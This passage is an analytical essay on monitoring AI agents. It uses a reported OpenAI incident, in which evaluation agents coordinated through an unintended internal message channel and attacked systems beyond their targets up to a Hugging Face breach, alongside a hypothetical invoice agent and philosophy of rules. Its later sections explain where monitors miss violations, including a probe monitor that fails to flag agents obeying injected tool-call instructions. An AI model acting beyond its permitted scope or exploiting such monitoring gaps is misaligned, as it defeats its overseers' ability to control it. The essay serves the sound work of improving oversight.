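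Information also failed to reach some people within OpenAI. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that this channel existed or understand why the communication mattered. Each group could therefore judge an alarm without seeing evidence their colleagues already had.

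### When the test consists of attacks

An alarm is evidence of a violation only if the behaviour that triggers it is more common in violating sessions than in permitted ones. Suppose the invoice agent searches the company's network for computers it can connect to. This might happen in half of all violating sessions but only one permitted session in 10,000. Seeing it would multiply the odds of a violation by 5,000, so the reviewer should act immediately.

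In a test of hacking ability, network searches might occur in 50% of violating sessions and 40% of permitted ones, so a search would multiply the odds of a violation by only 1.25. A monitor trained on past sessions of the test would treat these searches as normal, while one trained on office work would flag 40% of the permitted sessions.

This may help explain the decision on 27 June, since responders had traced the activity to a test in which they expected agents to carry out attacks, but OpenAI does not give its reason. Tracing the activity to the test did not show whether it was permitted, because an agent may be allowed to attack its assigned computer but not the network that connects that computer to everything else.

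For such tests, a monitor should give less weight to the type of action and more to its target. The builders could list the systems that each agent may attack and have the monitor raise an alarm when the agent reaches any other system. Because this rule is written rather than learned from the reference data, it works even if attacks beyond the assigned target are common in that data.

The odds also depend on the task. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI calculated these percentages after the incident, but a company could apply the idea beforehand by giving more attention to agents that have been stuck for a long time.

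OpenAI also reports that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence that they would have prevented the incident. A safeguard that detects cyberattacks would presumably flag the permitted attacks in the test as well, and reviewers would still have to find the few that were not permitted. In a more relevant experiment, OpenAI used a second model to review actions that needed special permission. In preliminary tests, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session examined. OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the model would have flagged.

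### Evidence and hindsight

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The record supports part of the criticism. People investigated the alarm on 27 June, discovered that agents were using a service in a way nobody had intended, and let the evaluation continue. They could have recognised that something had gone wrong with the test without knowing about later events. On 5 July, OpenAI did shut down the affected service, withdraw the agents' credentials and restrict what they could do, but it mistakenly believed that these measures were sufficient.

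We don't know whether stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI might have fixed the problem it had found, restarted the test and faced a similar problem in July, as happened after the alarm on 5 July.

We also don't know how many other alarms OpenAI's staff handled during those weeks. Someone who works backwards from the intrusion will notice the alarms connected to it and overlook the rest. If the invoice agent's company discovered a serious theft, its reviewers would have seen about 590 alarms in the previous 23 days, the time between 27 June and 20 July. Two or three of those might look like obvious warnings once everyone knew about the theft. To judge the reviewers fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless.

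OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding rather than research runs such as these. It says the expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident in detail, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. The claim would be more convincing with a false alarm rate and results from incidents that the designers had not studied.

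### What a reviewer needs to see

Snowflake's experience suggests showing the reviewer the original request, the agent's actions in order, any evidence of authorisation and the actual outcome. For an alarm about an invoice payment, the reviewer should be able to see:

- the invoice, the purchase order and the name of the person who assigned the task;
- every tool call with its inputs and results, including the destination account;
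- the approvals on record, with their dates and limits;
- the bank's record of whether the money has left;
- earlier alarms about the same agent, supplier or account, and what reviewers concluded.

The bank's record matters because the agent's own log may be wrong. Reviewers also benefit from seeing earlier alarms, because one team may already have the evidence another needs, as happened at OpenAI.

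A language model's explanation can save time, but a finding such as "systematic scraping, critical" may also persuade the reviewer before they have looked at the evidence. The reviewer should at least be able to trace each claim in the explanation to the log entry that supports it, as Snowflake's reviewers can.

Reviewers also need to know when a stage has failed. If the language model returns an empty answer, a poorly written program might treat the session as harmless. Snowflake's system records such failures separately and keeps the case open until it has resolved them. Its reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and nobody can overwrite an earlier one. A later reviewer can then see why a colleague dismissed a similar alarm.

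### While a case is undecided

Some cases will remain unclear after 20 minutes, as 26 of Snowflake's did after a detailed review. The company then has to decide whether the agent may continue in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *L* the loss that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing permitted work. Pausing is worthwhile if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

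Suppose that delaying a permitted payment costs the company €50 and letting a forbidden one through costs €5,000. The company should then hold any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being a violation. A payment that sets off a new alarm has a 3.1% chance, so the agent should hold it as soon as the alarm goes off, even though it is probably permitted. On an average day, holding 25 permitted payments costs €1,250 and stopping 0.8 forbidden ones saves €4,000. If violations were ten times rarer, the chance would be 0.3%, and holding every flagged payment would cost more than it saved.

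The result also depends on how much the company pauses. Stopping the whole agent for a day would delay 5,000 invoices, which could cost far more than one fraudulent payment. It's usually better to block only the action that would be hard to reverse and let other work continue. A full stop is easier to justify if several alarms suggest that the agent itself is at fault.

Waiting for more evidence can be sensible when the agent can't do serious harm in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. For the invoice agent, a second alarm from an independent monitor with the same error rates would raise the probability of a violation from 3.1% to about 84%. But the company should hold the payment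 while it waits for that alarm, because an alarm that comes after the payment goes through is too late to stop it.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for its most serious alarms, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary. These alarms reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Under such a rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have been expected to pause unless they had evidence that it was safe to continue.

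Meeting a time limit also requires enough reviewers. If five of the invoice agent's alarms arrive together and one person needs 20 minutes for each, that person can resolve only one within half an hour. The other four payments have to wait, and the company needs to tell the suppliers who will decide and when.

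## Judging whether a departure is a violation

An alarm shows a reviewer how a session differs from past ones, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. Philosophers have long argued about a general version of this problem, which is what we can conclude when things stop going the way they always have.

### Hume on uniform experience

The best-known discussion is David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748), in which he asked whether testimony could ever justify belief in a miracle. He began with the principle that wise people match their beliefs to the evidence. If an experiment has gone one way a hundred times and another way fifty times, we should expect the more common result only with hesitation. If it has gone the other way only once, we can be fairly confident. If it has never gone the other way, we have what he calls a proof, an argument from experience that leaves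 no room for doubt.

Hume defines a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature, which he thinks are established by uniform experience. A healthy man's sudden death is unusual but not a miracle, because people have often seen it happen. A dead man's return to life would be a miracle, because nobody has ever observed it. Hume concludes that there is a proof against every miracle, and that testimony can establish one only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

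Hume knew that uniform experience can mislead. He describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, even though his conclusion was false, because the reports concerned unfamiliar conditions and events unlike any he had experienced. Hume adds in a note that nobody could have predicted ice by watching water in a warm country, since water turns solid all at once rather than thickening gradually as it cools. The people of Sumatra had always seen liquid water at home but had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be certain what it would do there. For this reason, Hume calls ice extraordinary rather than miraculous.

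Hume gives two further examples of departures from experience, and he would accept one report but reject the other. Suppose that writers in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers found the same tradition everywhere. Hume thinks philosophers should accept the report and look for the cause, since many other things suggest that nature can decay. But if every historian of England reported that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, he would conclude that someone had faked her death.

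### Price's die and Earman's protons

Richard Price, a minister who also wrote about probability, replied to Hume in 1767. John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints the reply alongside Earman's own criticism. Price imagines a solid of unknown construction that shows the same face in a million throws. He says we should expect that face on the next throw but have no reason to believe the solid will never show another.

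Price had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes' work on probability after Bayes died, and Bayes' method makes the point exact. Let *p* be the chance that the solid shows this face, and suppose that before the first throw every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the face comes up in all of the first *n* throws, the probability that it also comes up in all of the next *r* is

∫ *p*ⁿ⁺ʳ d*p* / ∫ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *r* + 1)

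with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After a million throws, the probability for the next throw is 1,000,001/1,000,002. For the next million throws it is only about one half, and for the next billion about 0.1%. As *r* grows without limit, the probability falls to zero. A very long run can therefore make us almost certain about the next case without giving any support to a law that has no exceptions.

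Earman thinks this goes too far. The result depends on Bayes' starting assumption, which assigns zero probability to *p* being exactly 1. Someone who starts by giving an exceptionless law some probability can become more and more confident in it as the evidence accumulates.

He considers Hume's mistake much worse. On Earman's reading, Hume gives a law a probability of 1 once experience has been uniform for long enough. An exception *M* then has a probability of zero given past experience *E*, and by Bayes' theorem any new evidence *E*′ leaves it there:

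P(*M* | *E*, *E*′) = P(*E*′ | *M*, *E*) × 0 / P(*E*′ | *E*) = 0

Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons without confirming a single decay, yet they still fund experiments to look for one. If they followed this rule and gave zero probability to anything never observed, they would have no reason to look. Under the same rule, no number of honest travellers could persuade the Indian prince that ice exists. Pointing out that conditions in Muscovy are different does not help much, because the prince would first have to discover that temperature matters. Earman suggests that the prince had some clues, since steam condenses and molten metal hardens as they cool. He could therefore have given ice a small probability instead of none.

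### In defence of Hume

Millican (2013) argues in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* that Hume never held the rule that Earman attacks. Hume wrote in a 1761 letter that there are degrees of proof and that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. If so, a proof from uniform experience must fall short of complete certainty, and new evidence can outweigh it. Millican complains that Earman omits this remark when he sets out his reading, but Earman quotes it a few pages later and answers that it makes the difference between a miracle and a mere surprise a matter of degree. That seems right, but Hume's defenders can accept it. Millican himself treats a miracle as an extreme case of an improbable event.

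Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, argues that a Bayesian version of Hume's account of evidence misrepresents it, because the account is not mathematical and belongs to a tradition that goes back to Roman law. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, distinguishes an argument from the rarity of miracles, which gives strong evidence against them but which testimony could still overcome, from an argument from the constancy of natural laws, which treats the evidence as decisive. Earman's criticism is strongest against the argument from constancy.

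Millican also tests Hume's rule about testimony. Suppose a certain kind of report is false with probability *f*, whatever it is about, and the reported event has probability *m*. By the same base-rate reasoning that applies to alarms, the report is more likely true than false exactly when *f* < *m*, which matches Hume's rule.

But the rule fails when a false report could take many forms. In 1967, a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one BBC racing report in 20 contained a mistake, a listener would have been right to believe the report of Foinavon's win, because a mistaken reporter would have been very unlikely to name that horse, that jockey and that fence. Price made the same point about lotteries. Every winning number is extremely improbable, but we believe the newspaper that prints it. He added that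 we would hesitate to believe someone who told us that number 1 had come up first, but would readily accept number 1,500. The two are equally improbable, but people have more reason to invent the striking one, so improbability alone is a poor ground for suspicion.

### Laws that describe and laws that prescribe

An exception refutes a law that describes what happens, but not a rule that prescribes what people must do. When the prince learns about ice, he should give up his belief that water is always liquid rather than blame the water. When a driver goes through a red light, the traffic law still applies, and it is why we can say the driver did something wrong.

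Hume's word "violation" is awkward if laws of nature only summarise regularities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* points out that an apparent violation would then most naturally indicate that the supposed law was never a law. It describes two ways round this. Richard Swinburne suggests that a miracle is an exception that would not happen again in the same circumstances. If the law is simple and explains a great deal, it may be more reasonable to keep it and accept one exception than to replace it with something far more complicated. J. L. Mackie says that laws of nature describe how the world works when nothing outside it interferes, so a miracle is an intrusion and not a counterexample.

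A descriptive law could survive a miracle because the miracle is isolated, as Swinburne suggests, or because it has an outside cause, as Mackie suggests. Neither explanation implies that the miracle, such as a god raising the dead, was wrong.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. If the man's list includes butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man took margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A model of normal behaviour resembles the detective's list, and a specification resembles the shopper's.

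So a regularity alone can show only that something is an exception. To call it a violation, we also need a premise about what someone was required to do. Hume similarly complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. A written specification can supply the missing premise, but people also follow many unwritten rules, and we may be tempted to infer these from their past behaviour.

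### Habits and rules

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why this is difficult. Suppose most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and the men take off their hats in church. Both customs are regular, but only the one about hats is a rule. Others will criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and will think the criticism justified. At least some of them also treat taking off hats in church as a standard for everyone, including themselves. Hart calls this attitude the internal aspect of rules. The cinema-goers need not take this attitude towards a neighbour who stays at home.

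MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Hart illustrate the difference with a traffic light. An observer who knows nothing about traffic laws can learn to see a red light as a sign that cars will stop, while drivers see it as a reason to stop. The observer could predict perfectly what drivers will do without knowing what they ought to do. Hart used this distinction against John Austin, a nineteenth-century lawyer who explained law through threats and the habit of obedience. In Segatti's summary, Hart objects that such a theory can't distinguish people who merely behave alike from people who comply with a rule.

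Criticism is also behaviour, so an observer can record it. Hart allows for this, since an outsider can notice that a group accepts a rule without personally accepting it. Reprimands, apologies and corrections are therefore much better evidence of a rule than conformity is, and someone who wants to discover unwritten rules should look for them. However, they show only that people accept the rule, which may still be a bad one.

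Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection, that rules can't all consist of practices because people assert some rules that no practice supports. For example, a vegetarian may say that nobody should kill animals for food in a society where almost everyone eats meat. Hart later accepted that his account covers only rules that exist by convention, which still include most of the unwritten rules of an office or a profession.

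### Grue

Even when past conduct followed a rule, it may fit several rules. Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that ordinary predictions face a similar difficulty. He calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, which means that it is either green and first examined before 2031, or blue and not examined before then. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Under the first generalisation, a blue emerald dug up and examined in 2031 would be the exception, while under the second, a green one would be.

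Goodman argues that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date in its definition only because we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean the reverse of grue: blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would think "green" was the word with a date in its definition, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

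Goodman's own solution is entrenchment. We should prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none. This describes what we do, but it seems to make good reasoning depend on the history of our vocabulary. It also gives little guidance in a new field, where no description has much of a record.

David Lewis instead appealed to natural properties in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Green things really resemble one another, whereas a green emerald from 2029 and a blue one from 2031 do not, even if both are grue. On this view, the difference lies in the world rather than in our habits of speech. But it is hard to find out which properties are natural without relying on the predictions we already trust.

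### Quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the puzzle to rules themselves. In its example, someone has added many numbers, all smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

| Problem | Answer if the rule is "plus" | Answer if the rule is "quus" |
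|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 and 41 | 71 | 71 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All the person's past answers fit both rules, addition and quus. If the rule was quus, 125 is a mistake. Goodman's puzzle is about what to expect. Kripke's sceptic may fully expect the person to say 125, but he wants to know what makes that answer correct.

Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by saying the person was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. First, people's dispositions are limited. Some numbers are so long that anyone would die before reading them to the end, yet they still have a correct sum. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is adding badly, but if dispositions settled the rule, this person would be following some other rule perfectly. The sceptic asked what the person should do, which can't be settled by a disposition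 because it determines only what they will do.

Simon Blackburn defended the reply by including more dispositions, such as the disposition to withdraw an answer after checking it. This improves the reply by separating slips from considered answers. But some people make the same mistake every time they check. To exclude those mistakes, we would have to say which checks are reliable, which is hard to do without already knowing which answers are right.

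Lewis' natural properties offer another solution. Addition is a more natural operation than quus, so it is a better candidate for what "plus" means. I find this plausible for arithmetic but much less so for rules that people make for one another.

Human rules often change at an arbitrary point. A tax rate that jumps once income passes a certain figure is more like quus than plus, so we can't assume the simplest rule that fits past conduct is the one in force.

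Kripke's own answer is that we say someone means "plus" when their answers agree with other people's and they accept correction when their answers differ. This brings back the criticism and correction that Hart thought essential to rules, but it leaves unclear what to say when a whole community makes the same mistake.

### Regularities as evidence of a convention

Past conduct can still be evidence for stronger claims than "this usually happens", such as the claim that a convention exists. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis describes a town where the telephone company cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people rang back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. One had to ring back while the other waited, and it hardly mattered which. The townspeople settled on a pattern in which the original caller rang back.

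For Lewis, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when it is common knowledge in the group that:

- nearly everyone conforms to it;
- nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to conform;
- people have roughly the same preferences about how their actions should combine;
- each prefers that everyone conform, provided nearly everyone does;
- each would equally have preferred conformity to some alternative, had nearly everyone followed that instead.

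(Common knowledge means that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.)

The last condition helps separate conventions from other regularities. Everybody in the town ate, but not by convention, because there was no alternative they could have agreed on. Someone who departs from a convention usually acts against their own preferences and disappoints others' reasonable expectations. Lewis thought this is why people tend to think they ought to follow conventions.

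Margaret Gilbert objected in *On Social Facts* (1989) that expectations and preferences may make a departure from a convention foolish without giving anyone the right to complain about it. She thinks this right comes from a joint commitment, which Lewis's definition of convention doesn't require. Conventions can also be bad. If building firms take turns submitting the lowest bid so that each wins a contract at a high price, a firm that bids honestly breaks their convention but does nothing wrong. We can therefore call a departure from a convention a violation only if the people concerned had a duty to keep the convention.

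### Regularities as evidence of a function

We also judge that something has gone wrong when it fails to do what it is for. A heart that stops pumping malfunctions, even though it breaks no rule. Christopher Boorse's account of this in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) is partly statistical. He defines an organ's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction in a reference class, such as people of the same sex and a similar age, and counts an organ as unhealthy if it performs well below the typical level.

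Boorse's account is more careful than equating the normal with the common, because it counts only contributions to survival and reproduction. But typical performance can decline. If a disease made everyone blind, the typical human eye would eventually contribute nothing, and blindness would no longer count as a malfunction. Measuring typical performance over a longer period only delays this result.

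Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) defines function by history instead of frequency. The proper function of a thing is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that helps to explain why more of them came to exist. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today. Hearts make a noise with every beat, but the noise did nothing to keep their owners alive, so it is not a function. On this account, a regularity is evidence of a function only when it helped the thing to persist or spread.

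The standard objection to Millikan's account is an imaginary case from Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living man. The copy's heart pumps blood as well as anyone's, but it has no history, so for Millikan it has no function. She accepts this, though many people find it hard to believe. A more practical limit is that the account can count something as a malfunction even when nobody should want it repaired. For example, a confidence trick that spreads because it makes money has the function of taking money from its victims, so it malfunctions when it fails to do so.

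### Departures that demand an explanation

Martin Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), identifies a kind of evidence that doesn't reduce to high probability. In one of his examples, a computer randomly sets its background colour each time it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner switches it on and leaves the room, believing on the basis of the odds that the screen is blue. A colleague walks in and sees that it is blue.

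The owner's belief may well be more probable, since people misjudge colours more often than once in a million times. Most of us would still say that the colleague has the better justification. Smith's explanation is that if the screen were in fact red, the owner's error would need no explanation beyond bad luck, whereas the colleague's would mean that something had gone wrong, perhaps with the lighting or the colleague's eyesight.

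Smith calls the colleague's kind of evidence normic support. In his sense, a situation is less normal if it needs more explanation. Evidence *E* normically supports a claim *P* if the most normal situation in which *E* is true and *P* is false is less normal than the most normal situation in which both are true. Two departures can therefore be equally improbable even though only one needs an explanation. In later work on decisions, including *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith uses normality instead of a fixed probability threshold to identify which risks people may ignore.

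One objection to Smith's account concerns large collections of claims. Suppose a careful editor checks 10,000 statements in an encyclopedia, and the evidence normically supports each of them. On Smith's account, it also supports the claim that all 10,000 are true, because an error anywhere would need explaining. But if on average one in 5,000 checked statements is wrong, and errors are independent, there is an 86% chance of at least one error. Smith accepts that we can be justified in believing something so improbable, which many philosophers consider a reason to reject his account.

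Another difficulty is that the account relies on judgements about what is normal. If these are based only on frequencies, the account becomes a statistical one. If they are based on an understanding of how things work, someone has to supply that understanding. Even a departure that needs explaining may have an innocent explanation.

### An unusual payment

Suppose that the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay a customs bill in yen, and to be quick about it. The agent finds the purchase order, converts the currency, pays into a verified account and enters the payment in the ledger. It doesn't check the supplier's record, as it normally would. The monitor raises an alarm. The payment complies with all three rules in the specification, none of which mentions the check. Each verdict open to the reviewer needs different premises:

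| Verdict | Facts about what happened | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| It was an exception. | No reference session has this pattern of tool calls. | Tool calls are a sensible way to group sessions. |
| It demands an explanation. | The agent could have checked the record and normally does. | The agent doesn't skip checks at random when it is working properly. |
| It broke a convention. | Staff release payments because they expect the agent to have made the check, and everyone involved knows this. | The arrangement meets Lewis' other conditions and covers customs bills. |
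| It was a malfunction. | The company kept the check because it had stopped fraudulent payments. | The check serves the same purpose for customs bills. |
| It was a violation. | The agent paid without making the check. | A rule in force required the check for this payment, and nobody with the authority to waive it had done so. |
| It was permitted. | The manager asked for the payment. | The manager had the authority to order it, and no rule in force required the check or the manager had validly waived it. |

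The reviewer can establish from the logs that the yen payment is an exception, although even that depends on how the builders describe the sessions. Every payment in the reference data may have been in euros and also in the currency of the invoice. The yen payment would then depart from the first regularity but conform to the second. Goodman's puzzle raises the same problem using invented words.

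It is also reasonable to ask for an explanation. The manager's request for speed may be one, but it is not obviously permission to skip a check.

To call the payment a violation, the reviewer needs evidence of an unwritten rule, ideally the kind Hart describes. If finance staff have reversed earlier payments because the agent skipped the check, and treated the omission as a fault, they probably accept a rule that requires it. But if all those payments went to commercial suppliers, the staff's conduct fits both a rule that covers every payment and one that exempts public authorities. More records of the same kind would not help the reviewer choose between them, so the reviewer has to ask whoever has the authority to say which rule applied. If that person decides only now that customs bills need the check, the decision applies to future payments and does not make this one a violation.

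## Testing the monitor and keeping it current

Reviewers judge only the sessions that the monitor flags, so their decisions reveal little about the violations it misses. To estimate how many it misses, the company has to run the monitor on known violations. The company has few real examples, and the next violation may be of a kind nobody has seen. The agent will also change, so a good test result may no longer hold months later.

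### What AUROC leaves out

So far we have assumed that the invoice agent's monitor catches 80% of violations. Researchers more often report AUROC, the ranking measure we met earlier. If ties count as half, it is:

AUROC = P(*A*ᵥ > *A*ₚ) + ½ P(*A*ᵥ = *A*ₚ)

Here *A*ᵥ is the violation's score and *A*ₚ is the permitted session's. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests detectors of faulty tool calls, recommends AUROC for comparing models because it does not depend on how common the faults are. But AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, and the company will use only one.

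Two monitors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of violations at a low false alarm rate. For example, one monitor might score 90% of violations above every permitted session and the rest at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Another might give every violation the same score, higher than the scores of exactly 95% of permitted sessions, which also gives an AUROC of 0.95. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the first monitor catches about 90% of violations and the second catches none.

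For a more typical case, suppose the scores of permitted sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of violations follow one with mean *d* and the same spread. The difference between a random violation's score and a random permitted session's score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

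AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. An AUROC of 0.95 requires *d*/√2 = 1.645, so *d* = 2.33. For a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold *t* has to be 2.58, because 0.5% of permitted sessions score higher than that. The detection rate is the share of violations above *t*:

Φ(*d* − *t*) = Φ(2.33 − 2.58) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 40%

For a false alarm rate of 0.016%, *t* is 3.60, and the detection rate is Φ(−1.27), or about 10%. The same calculation for other values gives:

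| AUROC | Detection rate at 0.5% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.016% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 38% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 78% |

If the invoice agent's scores follow these curves, the monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.992 to catch 80% of violations at the company's threshold. The earlier calculation also assumed a detection rate of 80% when it found that half of all alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.016%. With an AUROC of 0.95, only about 11% of alarms would be real at that false alarm rate, and the monitor would catch one violation every ten days.

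Real scores need not follow normal curves, but experiments show similar gaps. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's activations. One monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. The threshold was cautious because Gao had only 69 calibration examples, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.7%. At that rate, the normal curves predict that it would catch about 48%, so the monitor did better than predicted.

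Another monitor did much worse. It was designed to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had hidden in the result of a tool call. Its AUROC on single attempts was 0.922. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten and set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 7.6%, but even that is too low to be useful. Two related monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases but produced them in 18.7% and 20.0%, so the calibration cases evidently differed from the test cases.

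A monitor with a higher AUROC can still be a worse alarm. When Gao retrained a monitor with a focus on false alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell. This result was exploratory, on test data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at 5% failed. It still shows why a company should choose a monitor by its detection rate at the false alarm rate the company can tolerate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports detection at a false alarm rate of 1% for this reason.

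A monitor's measured precision also depends on which permitted sessions are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision would be 7.6% if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. Its precision would be 11.7% if the harmless sessions in the test were all routine, and 3.9% if they were all easy to mistake for attacks. A test for the invoice agent should therefore include plenty of year-end corrections and customs bills in yen.

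### Unusual inputs and actual errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that people want a monitor to stop the system's errors. Many researchers instead score a monitor by whether it recognises unusual inputs, which Guérin and colleagues consider a poor substitute. They study neural networks that classify pictures. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for picture *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct one, an ideal monitor rejects *x* exactly when *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*), however strange or ordinary the picture looks.

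A monitor that detects unusual inputs can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. When the researchers doubled the brightness of pictures, one network still classified 80% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected all brightened pictures would mostly reject correct answers. The network also misclassified some ordinary pictures, which a detector of unusual pictures would accept.

Guérin and colleagues measured the second problem by simulating a perfect detector of unusual pictures, using their knowledge of which pictures were unusual. They tried it on 54 combinations of network and test set. In most of the easiest tests, which used pictures of objects the network had no label for, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the unusual pictures were altered versions of ordinary ones. The researchers also ranked six real monitors on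 detecting unusual inputs and on catching the network's errors, and the two rankings did not match.

A test that counted new patterns as successes would give a perfect score to a detector that flags every new pattern and nothing else. For the invoice agent, that detector would flag about 150 permitted sessions a day and miss every payment to an unverified account made with the usual tool calls.

The argument is harder to apply to agents than to pictures because invoice sessions, unlike labelled pictures, do not come with correct answers. Somebody has to decide from the specification which test sessions are violations, and some will be as unclear as the missing supplier check. Detecting an error also does not prevent it if the alarm comes after the payment has gone through, and an unnecessary interruption can itself do harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022)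 treats missed errors as a loss of safety and needless alarms as a loss of availability. Gao cites earlier work in which interventions by a checker with an AUROC of 0.94 could make a system less successful.

### Planted violations

Real violations are scarce, so builders test the monitor with artificial ones. They can edit the record of a normal session so that it shows the agent breaking a rule, or run the agent in a test environment with a trap, such as an invoice that falsely claims a manager's approval. If they slip some of these records into the reviewers' queue, they also learn whether reviewers recognise violations.

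Suppose the monitor catches all 20 planted violations. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the lowest detection rate *d* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

*d*²⁰ = 0.05, so *d* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If the monitor succeeds in all 20 attempts, the builders can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above about 86%. If it misses one, that lower limit drops to 78%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, they would need 59 successes in 59 attempts.

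The limit covers only violations of the kind the builders planted. If all 20 were versions of the payroll theft with different file names and addresses, the result says nothing about split payments. To estimate how the monitor will do on a kind of violation that nobody has foreseen, the builders can pretend not to have foreseen one. They sort the planted violations into families, put one whole family aside, and choose the features, score and threshold using only the others. Then they test the monitor on the family they put aside, and repeat this for each family. Here are some invented results with 20 cases per family:

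| Family | Caught when builders had used this family | Caught when builders had put it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier check skipped | 20 | 19 |
| Company data sent outside | 20 | 17 |
| Agent's own log altered | 19 | 8 |
| Payment split to avoid approval | 18 | 5 |
| Payment to an unverified account | 19 | 3 |

The monitor caught 96% of violations that resembled ones its builders had used, but 52% of the others. Even the 52% figure is a rough guide to future performance, because these families are not a random sample of all possible violations. The spread between 3 and 19 is more informative than the average because it shows that the monitor detects changes in the order of tool calls but rarely detects changes in their contents.

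This precaution matters even for a monitor that learns only from normal sessions, since its builders may have added the destination account to the features after thinking about unverified accounts. When they hold out that family, they also have to remove the feature, and it is hard for them to design as if they had never had the idea. It works better if someone outside the team writes the last family and keeps it secret until the design is final.

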